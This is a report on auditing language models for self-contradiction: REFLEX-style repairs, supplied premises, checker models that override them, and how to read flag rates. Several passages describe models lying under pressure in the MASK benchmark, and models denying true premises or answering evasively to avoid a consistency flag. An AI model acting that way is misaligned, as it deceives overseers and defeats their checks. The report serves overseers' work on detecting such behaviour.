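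*Maieutic Prompting* (2022) describes an earlier method, named after Socrates' comparison of himself to a midwife. It too has a language model generate explanations for why a statement would be true and why it would be false, then uses a solver to settle the conflicts among them. But as Kassner and colleagues point out, the method doesn't check whether the model accepts the rules that connect an explanation to a conclusion. A conflict could therefore depend on an inference that the model would reject if asked. Socrates avoids this problem in Vlastos's fourth step, where the other person has to agree that the premises imply the conclusion.

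### More consistent, but no more accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX with Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter language model that generates and judges reasons. Two of them had developed Entailer with another colleague. The team measured consistency as 100% minus the violation rate.

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
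| EntailmentBank (339 questions) | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA (500 questions) | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784 questions) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The repairs removed at least 65% of the violations on each set, but accuracy changed by a net two to five questions. Part of the gain in consistency was built in, because the solver's task is to satisfy the same rules used to count violations. The steady accuracy is more informative, because it shows that an overseer can't assume a model has become more accurate when it contradicts its own premises less often. Many of the conflicts may have concerned supporting statements that never affected the chosen answer, and some repairs replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

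Most of the improvement probably came from conflicts that need no bridging premise, such as those between a statement and its negation. On a development set, REFLEX reached 96.1% consistency. This fell to 90.4% without the constraints between statements and their negations, and to 93.8% without the rules that connect reasons to conclusions. Only the second drop concerns contradictions that depend on a bridging premise. The kinds of rule overlap, however, so the two drops are not separate shares of the improvement.

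To find out why REFLEX failed, Kassner and colleagues read 50 questions that it had answered incorrectly. They found a missing rule in about 30% of them and a false belief that the solver had not corrected in another 30% or so, though a question could fall under more than one heading. About 10% involved a bad rule, such as this one:

- Some people don't mind not moving for an hour.
- Breathing is a kind of movement.
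- Therefore some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

If a checker accepts that inference because the model does, it may flag compatible statements as contradictory. The flag would still show that the model has made a mistake, but the mistake would be accepting the inference rule. An overseer who lets the model judge inferences should therefore list the rule in the flag as another statement that may be false.

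### Newer systems

Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models but did not test it on them. Larger models still contradict themselves. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports that even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two leading models of early 2025, were not fully consistent when comparing points on a line or working out relationships in a family tree.

Several systems from 2026 use parts of the same procedure. In one of them, described in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, a model answers a series of questions about one case file. After each answer, the model restates its commitments in logical notation, and a solver checks whether all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a conflicting group, which the system tries to repair. This is closer to an audit than REFLEX is,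 because the conflicts are between answers to different questions.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a solver to what an AI agent states about its location, supplies and neighbours. The solver looks for the smallest set of statements that causes an inconsistency, and the system reports that set to the agent so it can revise its beliefs. Such a short list would also help an overseer, who could read a few statements instead of hundreds. Showing the list to the audited model calls for more caution, because the model can remove the contradiction by withdrawing a true premise.

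A model may also add a premise while reasoning, without being asked. *LogicTrack* (2026), which audits models' reasoning with logic solvers, includes a prompt telling a language model how to judge such assumptions. If the context mentions an infant, the model should accept "infants are babies". If the context describes a round dog and a green cat, it should reject "we don't know if cat is round", because this adds information to the context. But "infants are babies" also adds information, so the language model has to decide which additions are harmless. The premises therefore depend on its judgement as well as the audited model's.

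### When the premise and the answer share an error

When the background facts come from the audited model, its false beliefs can hide a contradiction or create a false one. Suppose the model says that a patient should avoid all NSAIDs but can take ibuprofen. These answers conflict, but the check will miss the conflict if the model believes ibuprofen is an antihistamine. If the model instead says the patient can take paracetamol, the answers are compatible, but the check will report a conflict if the model believes paracetamol is an NSAID.

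REFLEX made one of its mistakes by resolving a conflict that a false belief had created. The question was which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it also believed strongly that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. These beliefs contradicted its correct answer, so the solver changed the answer to a wrong one.

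A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many conflicts a checker will miss when it relies on that model's premises. Suppose a model classifies 98% of drugs correctly, and 100 pairs of its answers would conflict under the right classifications. It may have given bad advice in some of those cases because it misunderstood the drug, so it is likely to classify those drugs less accurately than others. If it classifies the drug correctly in only 60 of the 100 cases, the checker will miss 40 conflicts, not the two an overseer might expect from the 98% figure.

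### Premises the model never offers

Sometimes the model leaves out a relevant fact without having a false belief about it. When asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the liver, a lung or a kidney, REFLEX wrongly chose the lung because the model never produced the rule that someone with two lungs can live without one of them. The model might well have judged the rule true if prompted with it.

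An overseer can avoid many omissions by proposing each premise herself and asking the model only to agree, as Socrates does with the people he questions. She could turn a drug database into a list of questions such as "Is ibuprofen an NSAID?" and use only the facts that the model accepts. The model would still supply the premises, but the list would also expose some shared errors. If the model rejects a fact in the database, the overseer has a disagreement to investigate, even though the rejection prevents the check from flagging a contradiction.

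This only partly solves the problem, because the one fact that matters may be missing from the database and unknown to the overseer. Asking the model about connections as well, for example "What do these two recommendations have in common?", may bring up facts that no list includes. This works best if the question doesn't reveal that someone is looking for a contradiction.

### Answers given to avoid a contradiction

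In the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Callicles whether the pleasant and the good are the same. In the Perseus Digital Library translation, Callicles says they are, to keep his statement consistent. Socrates objects that someone who speaks against his own convictions is no longer a fit partner for seeking the truth.

An AI model could avoid a flag in the same way. It might deny that ibuprofen is an NSAID, or reply that classifications vary and that the patient should ask a doctor. Training could produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't intend to evade anything. If a developer rewards the model for having fewer flags, it earns the same reward for changing either piece of advice as for no longer agreeing that ibuprofen is an NSAID. The last change leaves the dangerous advice in place.

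There is evidence that models under pressure contradict what they say when asked neutrally. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 models on about 1,500 factual claims. They asked about each claim neutrally to find out what the model believed, and also put the model in a situation that pressured it to say something false. For example, if a model agreed when asked neutrally that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true, but wrote the opposite under pressure, they counted that as a lie.

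By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least of ten well-known models, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. None of the models for which Ren and colleagues show full results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Some of the remaining replies were evasive, and they counted these separately from lies. An auditor should do the same, because an evasive reply makes no claim that can be checked for contradictions.

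These percentages are uncertain because a language model classified the replies, and its final verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 86.4% of a sample of 150. Ren and colleagues also designed the situations so that a false statement would mislead someone, but they did not check each reply for an intention to deceive. A model that writes a false press statement at a user's request may be following instructions. The pressure on the models did not come from a consistency check, so the results don't show how often a model would deny a premise to pass one. They do show that a model's statements about a plain fact can depend on what it has been asked to achieve.

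In this test, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (correlation −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers may have trained later ones differently. Still, an overseer has no reason to assume that a model that knows more will be more candid about its premises.

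A qualified answer can be better than a plain yes, as when a model replies "aspirin is an NSAID, but doctors often mean to exclude low doses." To distinguish such an answer from evasion, the overseer could ask about the same fact in a setting where it doesn't bear on the model's own advice. If the model classifies ibuprofen as an NSAID without qualification in a pharmacology quiz but qualifies the answer when discussing its advice to the kidney patient, the difference deserves investigation.

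### Which conclusions are circular

The conclusion that at least one of the model's statements is false isn't circular, and it holds even if the model was insincere. Socrates needs Callicles to believe what he agrees to because he is examining the man and his beliefs, but an overseer checking whether a model makes false statements needs only the statements.

An auditor who wants to infer what a model believes from its answers must assume that the answers are sincere. Suppose the model's advice about ibuprofen conflicts with its reply about the drug's class. She might infer that its beliefs are confused, but it may have known the class and given the advice to please a user. If the audit is partly meant to test the model's honesty, assuming sincerity makes the inference circular.

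Because a model's premises and answers can share errors, it is circular to trust the premises over the answers, as REFLEX's solver in effect did with the river deltas. It is also circular to treat an absence of flags as a sign of accuracy. An overseer can at least check the premise identified in a flag, but without a flag doesn't know which premise to check.

When the audited model omits a relevant fact, the check can find fewer contradictions, just as it can when a gazetteer is missing a town. The omission isn't circular in itself, because it adds no untrustworthy premise to the check. But unlike a gazetteer's gaps, the model's omissions may depend on the answers being checked. A model that omits a drug interaction from its advice is likely to omit it again when listing relevant facts.

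### Better ways to ask

The overseer can reduce strategic answering by asking for the premises before anyone compares the answers. This also makes her less likely to keep rephrasing a question until the model agrees, which she may do if she already knows which premise would produce a flag. If a model wrongly answers yes to a false premise 10% of the time and its errors are independent, 20 attempts give her an 88% chance of at least one yes. She should therefore choose the wordings, and the rule for accepting a premise, in advance.

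Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents the model from adjusting its reply to fit its earlier answers. In forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4 broke one rule much less often when it worked out a question and its opposite together, which suggests that the separation matters. Answering them together may be a good way to produce a consistent forecast, but it would hide the inconsistency from an auditor. If the system remembers earlier conversations, the overseer has to switch that feature off or use a fresh account. A drawback of separate conversations is that the model may use "NSAID" in different senses, so the question should specify the sense that matters for the advice.

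Asking the model about a premise in several wordings guards against replies that depend on the phrasing. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) found that small models, with about 100 million parameters, scored under 70% for consistency between paraphrases such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "vipers are vertebrates". Current models are much larger, so the figure itself is out of date.

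Ren and colleagues used the same precaution with more recent models. They asked each model directly about each claim three times, without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the replies disagreed, they recorded the model as having no belief about the claim. In an audit, an indirect question might give the model a list of drugs and ask which ones a warning about NSAIDs covers. Such a question is harder to recognise as a request for a premise, but it may also test other things, such as whether the model read the warning correctly.

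Requiring the same reply to every wording of a question can be too strict. Suppose a model accepts a true premise 90% of the time under any given wording, and the replies are independent. It will accept the premise under all five wordings only 59% of the time, so the overseer would lose about two in five true premises. If she requires only three acceptances out of five, she keeps 99% of them. A premise that the model affirms in one wording and denies in another is still worth reporting, because the model has contradicted itself.

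When the overseer asks the audited model about a premise in several wordings, one of them should be the negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" A model that does this would grant almost any premise, and the checker would flag contradictions that come from its tendency to answer "true" rather than from its knowledge of the subject. If the model answers "true" to both the premise and its negation, the overseer should report the conflict and leave the premise out of the contradiction check.

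None of these precautions corrects an error that the model makes consistently. If it always classifies paracetamol as an NSAID, it will confirm that premise however the question is worded and in every conversation. The overseer could ask a pharmacist to confirm the premises behind the flags. Santana, one of the scholars in the debate about Socrates, argues that the premises of an elenchus carry more weight than the thesis because both speakers accept the premises, whereas only one accepts the thesis. A premise that both the pharmacist and the model accept has a similar advantage. It can't be dismissed as an opinion the model doesn't share, and the pharmacist's agreement gives a reason to think that one of the two answers is wrong.

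To save time, Kassner and colleagues suggest asking people to check the statements with the lowest model confidence. This would miss mistakes like the one about river deltas, because the model's confidence was high for both false premises. A pharmacist with an hour to spare would do better to start with the premises that support the most flags, whatever the model's confidence in them.

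## Whether the checker uses the premises it is given

Even if a pharmacist approves every premise in an audit, the checker may flag contradictions using knowledge she did not supply. A simple program can use only the facts on her list, but a language model can also use what it learned in training, without recording that it did so.

Suppose she gives such a checker the two ibuprofen answers and the premise that ibuprofen is an NSAID. If the checker flags the pair, it may have used her premise or what it had already learned about the drug's class. This hardly matters for ibuprofen. But if her clinic counts low-dose aspirin under "avoid all NSAIDs" and the checker has learned that many doctors don't, it may pass a pair of answers that conflict under the clinic's rule. The audit report would then list the clinic as the supplier of the premise, although the checker had applied its own.

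### Definitions that nobody wrote down

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected 253 questions for *WikiContradict*, each of which two Wikipedia passages answer differently. They classed 36% of the conflicts as implicit, meaning that a reader has to reason to see them. In one example from their instructions to annotators, one passage contains the word "monotypic" and the other the phrase "species to species". The instructions explain the conflict by defining a monotypic species as one with no subspecies.

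That definition is correct, but it doesn't make the passages conflict, because a species can lack subspecies and still belong to a genus with many other species. The passages conflict if the first describes a genus, because a monotypic genus contains only one species. A biologist would probably supply this second definition without noticing, and so might a language model. If the checker reports only "contradiction", the overseer can't tell which definition it used.

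A checker may also add premises that are false. Hou and colleagues revised 48 pairs of passages to remove the contradictions, then asked five models whether the passages still conflicted. GPT-4 correctly answered no for only 44% of the pairs, and Llama 3 70B for 48%. According to Hou and colleagues, both models made up reasons for a conflict in the remaining pairs. These two models had also been the best at finding the original contradictions, which suggests that they did well partly because they tended to answer yes. Mixtral, a weaker model, correctly answered no for 83% of the revised pairs but had found only 4% of the original contradictions. The models are old, and the question may have encouraged them to look for a conflict.

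### Obvious facts that the checker leaves out

A checker that adds no background facts of its own will miss a contradiction that depends on one, unless someone supplies it. When Hou and colleagues asked models about the original passages, GPT-4 identified 96.7% of the explicit conflicts and 76.5% of the implicit ones. Llama 3 70B identified 93.3% and 47.1%. The test had only 18 implicit conflicts, so the percentages for those are rough.

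Newer models still have difficulty with a related task, detecting conflicts between a user's requests. The 16 models that Wang and colleagues tested caught 25% of the conflicts when asked to classify the dialogues. When they simply replied to the user, they acknowledged the conflict in an average of 19.79% of replies, and the best model did so in 31.67%. The models may have ignored some conflicts in order to carry out the latest request, a reason that would not apply when checking two answers from another system.

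Asking directly did not help every model. GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict in 30.00% of its replies but correctly labelled only 11.67% of the same kind of dialogue when asked to classify it. Wang and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether replies recognised the conflict, and its own recall in the classification test was also 11.67%. Noticing that a reply mentions a conflict should be easier than finding one, but the reply scores still depend on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy.

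Supplying the missing reason would probably help, since models that stated the right reason were more likely to choose the right label. It might not be enough for a small model, because Qwen3.5-4B sometimes gave the right reason and still chose the wrong label. But after Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,487 artificial dialogues, it did better on their full test than the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. An overseer could therefore get better results from a small checker trained for the task than from a larger general-purpose one.

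### When memory overrules the supplied fact

Even if the overseer writes the premise into the prompt, the checker may rely on what it learned in training instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with models that grade answers. Each model receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is correct according to the reference.

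Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a false one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, they changed "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", an American actor. They also prepared two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. Given the false reference, a judge that follows its instructions should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

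The study tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. Some false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. The table shows the results for random replacements in SciQ, a set of science questions. When given the true references, each of these judges was more than 92% accurate.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference | Rejected the answer that didn't match it |
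|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o usually rejected an answer that agreed with the reference. In a contradiction check, this would be like flagging statements that are compatible under the overseer's premise. Qwen 2.5 72B usually accepted the true answer even though it disagreed with the reference, which would be like missing a contradiction.

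Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as common to all the judges, but GPT-5's overall accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. An overseer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a suitable checker. A larger model is not always better, since some did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Training a model to reason at length may help. On the SciQ questions above, accuracy fell by 49.3 points for the ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B and by 13.8 points for the version that reasons before answering.

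To test whether memory was the cause, Lee and colleagues also used false references that matched the judge's own wrong answer. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference agreed with their own answer. The loss was greater for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A judge may therefore be more likely to use an overseer's premise if it is this year's clinical guideline than if it gives a textbook term a special sense.

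Lee and colleagues then tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to follow the reference. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on SciQ when they replaced the true reference with a false one.

| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
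| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned answers | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Telling the judge to rely only on the reference helped on all four datasets but never removed the problem. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss for plausible replacements and increased it for random ones on three of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had relied on its own knowledge over the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

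A judge that rejects a false premise, such as Bing Russell being Mowgli's enemy, can be useful. If a data-entry mistake led a checker to treat ibuprofen as an antihistamine, the pharmacist would want to know. But she needs the checker to report its disagreement and still apply her premise, so that she can decide which is right. Premises in a real audit are also more like the plausible replacements than the random ones, and GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 22.0 points on the plausible ones under the standard instructions, depending on the dataset. The study tested answer grading, not contradiction checks, and Lee and colleagues caution that the same failure may not occur in other tasks.

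### Judging questions the checker can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six language models as correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues compared these marks with those of language-model judges given a human-written reference, a reference the judge had generated itself, or no reference.

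Every judge agreed with the experts more when it had a human-written reference. Without one, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct answer from a pair using its own reference, its agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.16 (where 0 is chance) on questions it had got wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with human-written references than GPT-4o did without them.

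A reference written by a model can be just as useful as one written by a person, provided it is right. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answers, and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance. This supports letting a model draft premises for a pharmacist to approve, but the pharmacist needs to check them carefully, because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the existing test were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

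Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that people had deliberately made wrong, and agreement fell to 0.21. So judges often follow a false reference, though the judges in Lee and colleagues' experiments often overruled one. An overseer can't count on a checker to apply a correct premise from her or reject a false one.

Like Lee and colleagues, Krumdick and colleagues tested answer grading. Neither study had a model look for contradictions between two answers. A full reference answer also gives a judge much more help than a bridging premise does. The financial references included the reasoning as well as the result, and each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. A premise such as "Ibuprofen is an NSAID" takes seconds to write, but the checker still has to draw the inference itself.

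### A checker that shares the audited model's memory

Using the same model to give the answers and check them is convenient, but it can undo the benefit of an outside premise. If the model misclassifies ibuprofen as an antihistamine, the pharmacist can supply the correct class, but the model may use its own classification instead of hers when it checks the two ibuprofen answers, and pass them. The error that caused the dangerous advice would then also prevent the check from detecting it.

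In the earlier example of 100 conflicting pairs, a check that relied on the model's own drug classes missed 40. If the pharmacist supplies the classes and a different model applies them faithfully, the check can find all 100. If the audited model applies them but uses its own classes in half of the cases where they differ from hers, the check misses 20. Her classes still help, but the check is again partly circular because it relies on some of the audited model's own classes.

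Using a model from another company may not solve the problem, because both models may have learned the same mistakes from a shared source such as Wikipedia. Before the audit, the overseer could ask the checker for the class of each drug on her list, without showing it her premises. If it gets a drug's class wrong, she should expect it to miss conflicts or report false ones, and have a person check the pairs involving that drug.

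She might instead hope to correct the checker's mistakes statistically, by having people review a small sample of its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the checker is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human-verified labels needed by more than half. This limit may well apply to a model that checks its own answers, because it has no knowledge that the audited model lacks.

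### Asking for a list of premises

The simplest test is to make the checker list every premise it used to flag a contradiction, including those it added. The overseer can then compare the list with the premises she supplied. In the Mowgli example, the judge's written reasoning clearly showed that it had overruled the reference.

How the overseer asks for the list can affect what the list leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested judges on answers that gave only half of the reference's content. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these answers as incomplete when it listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference, and 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each in the answer. The second method is almost exactly the check that the task required, so the size of the gain wouldn't carry over to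 checking for contradictions. But the result suggests that a checker should go through the overseer's premises one at a time, marking each as used, unused or disputed, before it lists any others.

A checker's list of premises shows what it wrote, which may differ from what produced its verdict. Zhang makes a similar point about instructions, which constrain what a judge writes but not what it computes. A checker could flag the ibuprofen pair from memory and then cite the pharmacist's premise because it was in the prompt.

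### Removing or negating a premise

The overseer can test whether the flag depends on her premise by deleting it and running the check again. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* describes a similar experiment with evidence for summaries. On 72 samples, removing the piece of evidence that seemed to contribute most to a model's response lowered the probability of that response much more than removing the piece that seemed to contribute least.

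If the flag disappears when the premise is removed, it probably depended on that premise. If the flag remains, the checker may have supplied the missing fact from its training, as most capable models could for ibuprofen. The flag may still be right, but the overseer can't claim that it rests only on her premise.

She can then replace the premise with its negation, "Ibuprofen is not an NSAID." In a bridged contradiction, the premise K and the answers A and B cannot all be true, so A and B together imply ¬K. Adding ¬K therefore introduces no new information. If the answers were compatible on their own, they remain compatible, and the checker should drop the flag.

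| Premise supplied | Premise removed | Premise negated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | No flag | No flag | The flag depends on the supplied premise |
| Flag | Flag | No flag | The checker knows the premise but accepts the overseer's correction |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | The checker overrules the overseer, or the conflict doesn't need this premise |
| No flag | No flag | No flag | The checker fails to use the premise, or the answers don't conflict |

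Suppose an audit produces 60 flags. When the supplied premises are removed, 40 flags remain, and 15 of those also remain when the premises are negated. The checker therefore needed the supplied premises for 20 flags. For another 25, it could supply the premise itself but dropped the flag when given the negation. The overseer should read the remaining 15, because they include any cases where the checker disregards the premise she gives it, along with pairs of answers that conflict directly or because of some other fact.

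The negation has to be exact. The negation of "all dogs have tails" is "some dogs don't have tails", not "no dogs have tails". She also has to remove any other premises that imply the original. If the background facts still state that ibuprofen is a propionic acid derivative and that all such drugs are NSAIDs, adding "ibuprofen is not an NSAID" makes the facts contradict each other. Even when the facts are consistent, the checker may report a conflict because the negated premise looks false, so the prompt should ask only whether the two answers can both be true if the listed facts are true.

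A language model may give different verdicts on the same prompt, so one run with the premise and one without it aren't enough. If the checker flags a pair nine times out of ten with the premise and eight times out of ten without it, the premise has made little visible difference. The position of the premise may also matter. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found that models tended to favour evidence that came earlier, but Hou and colleagues found little change when they reversed the order of two passages.

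The AWS system hands the deduction to a logic solver, which uses only the rules it receives, so a language model's memory can't interfere at that step. But a language model still has to translate the answers into logic. If it translates "can safely take ibuprofen" as "can safely take an NSAID", it has added the bridging premise that ibuprofen is an NSAID before the solver starts. The overseer can apply the same removal and negation tests to the whole system.

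A tester can use an invented drug to check whether a checker uses a premise it could not already have learned. Given the premise that Velorane is an NSAID, the checker should flag a contradiction between "This patient can safely take Velorane" and "This patient must avoid all NSAIDs". Without the premise, it should flag nothing. If it misses the contradiction, it has failed to use the premise. A checker that passes may still reject a premise about a real drug such as ibuprofen, because it has learned facts about ibuprofen that the premise can conflict with. The tester should therefore include some premises that are likely to conflict with what the checker has learned.

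## How flag rates change and how to compare them fairly

When an overseer changes the supplier of her premises, the flag rate usually changes too. She can't judge from the rate alone whether the check has improved, because a supplier can raise the rate either by finding more conflicts or by causing more false alarms.

### What goes into a flag rate

Write π for the share of checked pairs that hide a bridged contradiction. For one of these pairs to get a correct flag, someone has to propose the premise it needs (probability *q*), someone has to accept that premise (*a*), and the checker has to draw the inference (*d*). The other pairs are clean, but the checker still flags a share *f* of them, because someone accepted a false premise or the checker made a mistake. So

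flag rate = π × *q* × *a* × *d* + (1 − π) × *f*

Here *a* counts only proposed premises, and *d* counts only accepted ones. The formula leaves out cases where a false premise leads the checker to flag a pair that does conflict.

The value of π can be very low. Wang and colleagues had annotators look for implicit conflicts in 152 real dialogues between people and chatbots, but they found none they could label reliably. The annotators therefore wrote conflicting requests themselves, which made up 60 of the 100 dialogues in the test set. The 16 models caught 25% of the conflicts in that set. Although those dialogues contain users' requests rather than a model's answers, an overseer who pairs answers at random should also expect few conflicts.

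An overseer's flag rate also depends on how she selects the pairs to check. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts among 405 rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Those rules form 81,810 pairs, but the two rules in almost every pair concern unrelated behaviour, so they sorted the rules by topic and authority into 32 groups and searched within each group. If an overseer did the same with a model's answers, she would divide her flags by far fewer pairs, and her flag rate would rise even if she found the same conflicts.

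A checker can have the background fact it needs and still miss a contradiction, and a better supplier of facts would do little to fix that. In one case from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B identified that a late-night jazz show might not suit children. But because the user had written "also add", it treated the request as a natural extension of the family trip and reported no conflict. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in AI assistants with long memories. If a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The systems often retrieved the newer message but failed to act on it, and the best model answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly.

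### An invented audit of 10,000 pairs

In this invented example, an overseer checks 10,000 pairs of answers, of which 100 hide a conflict. That rate is close to the 1.2% of real conflicts that Ritter and colleagues found among web statements that looked contradictory. Two suppliers choose from the same list of proposed premises, which contains the right one for 80 of the 100 conflicts. The permissive supplier accepts 60 of those 80 premises, and the strict supplier accepts 40. When the checker has the right premise, it infers the conflict 90% of the time. It wrongly flags 1% of the clean pairs with the permissive supplier's premises and 0.1% with the strict supplier's.

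| | Permissive supplier | Strict supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the right premise | 60 | 40 |
| Right flags | 54 | 36 |
| Wrong flags | 99 | about 10 |
| Flag rate | 1.53% | 0.46% |
| Precision | 35% | 78% |

The permissive supplier's flag rate is more than three times the strict supplier's, but nearly two thirds of its flags are wrong, so its higher flag rate doesn't make it the better check. The strict supplier isn't better for every purpose either, because it misses 18 conflicts that the permissive one finds. To find those 18, the overseer has to read 107 more flags. At five minutes per flag, that is about half an hour for each extra conflict, which a hospital might think worthwhile and a travel agency might not.

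Most of the difference between the two flag rates comes from the clean pairs, because they outnumber the conflicting pairs 99 to 1. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation, where false positives dominate the measured rate when violations are rare. The true share of conflicts in the invented audit is 1%, which the permissive supplier's flag rate overstates by about half and the strict supplier's understates by about half.

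Requiring more proof for each flag can help. The system that Xie and colleagues built reports a conflict only if it can describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the problem. In one case, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to reply only with code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. People confirmed five of the system's 13 reports. The five other methods that Xie and colleagues tried had lower precision and found fewer confirmed conflicts. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the number that the system missed is unknown.

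### Correcting the rate for known errors

If the overseer knows how often the whole check errs, she can work back from the flag rate to the true share of conflicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of clean pairs that get no flag. For the permissive supplier, these are 0.54 and 0.99, so the formula gives (0.0153 − 0.01) / 0.53, or 1%. For the strict supplier, they are 0.36 and 0.999, and the formula also gives 1%. The corrected rates match, as they should, because both suppliers checked the same answers.

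The overseer has to estimate both figures from pairs that people have judged, and small errors matter a great deal when conflicts are rare. If she estimated the permissive supplier's specificity as 0.985 instead of 0.99, the formula would give about 6 conflicts instead of 100. A sample of 1,000 clean pairs would estimate a 1% rate of wrong flags only to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

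According to the same work, an overseer can apply the judge's error rates on one audited model to another only if the judge behaves the same way with both. That assumption might be reasonable when a drug database supplies the premises. When the audited model supplies them, it is part of the judge, so the error rates have to be measured again for each new model. An overseer who compares the flag rates of two models that each supply their own premises is using a different test for each.

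A flag rate near zero can be evidence that conflicts are rare if the check's recall is well established. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an automated judge of transaction agents flagged nothing in one case and had a recall of only about 0.2 elsewhere. It concludes that such a rate is uninformative about how common real defects are, which is too strong if the recall is well established. A check that reliably caught one conflict in five would have only about a 4% chance of flagging none of 15 conflicts, so flagging none would be evidence that there were fewer. But recall measured on one kind of conflict may not apply to another. If the audited model accepts no premise about drug classes, the check will miss every conflict that depends on one, however well it does on birthplaces.

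### Keeping the checker fixed

An overseer has to keep the checker the same to attribute a change in the flag rate to the supplier. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two programs to check whether evidence supported 2,000 claims written by Reddit Answers, a search tool that composes its replies from Reddit comments. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a language-model judge flagged 11.0%. Both programs flagged the same 8.7% of claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. An overseer who used MiniCheck with one supplier and the language model with another could mistake this 18-point gap for a difference between suppliers.

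Comparisons using the same checker may be safer. Finance had the highest share of unsupported claims with both checkers, at 37.5% with one and 13.5% with the other. A ranking may therefore stay the same when the checker changes, even if the rates differ, but an overseer should confirm this with a second checker.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt and the same claims, taken from two fact-checking datasets, and changed only the evidence. A comparison of suppliers of background facts needs this kind of design.

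| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% correct | 69.1% correct |
| Found by a keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen in advance as the right evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

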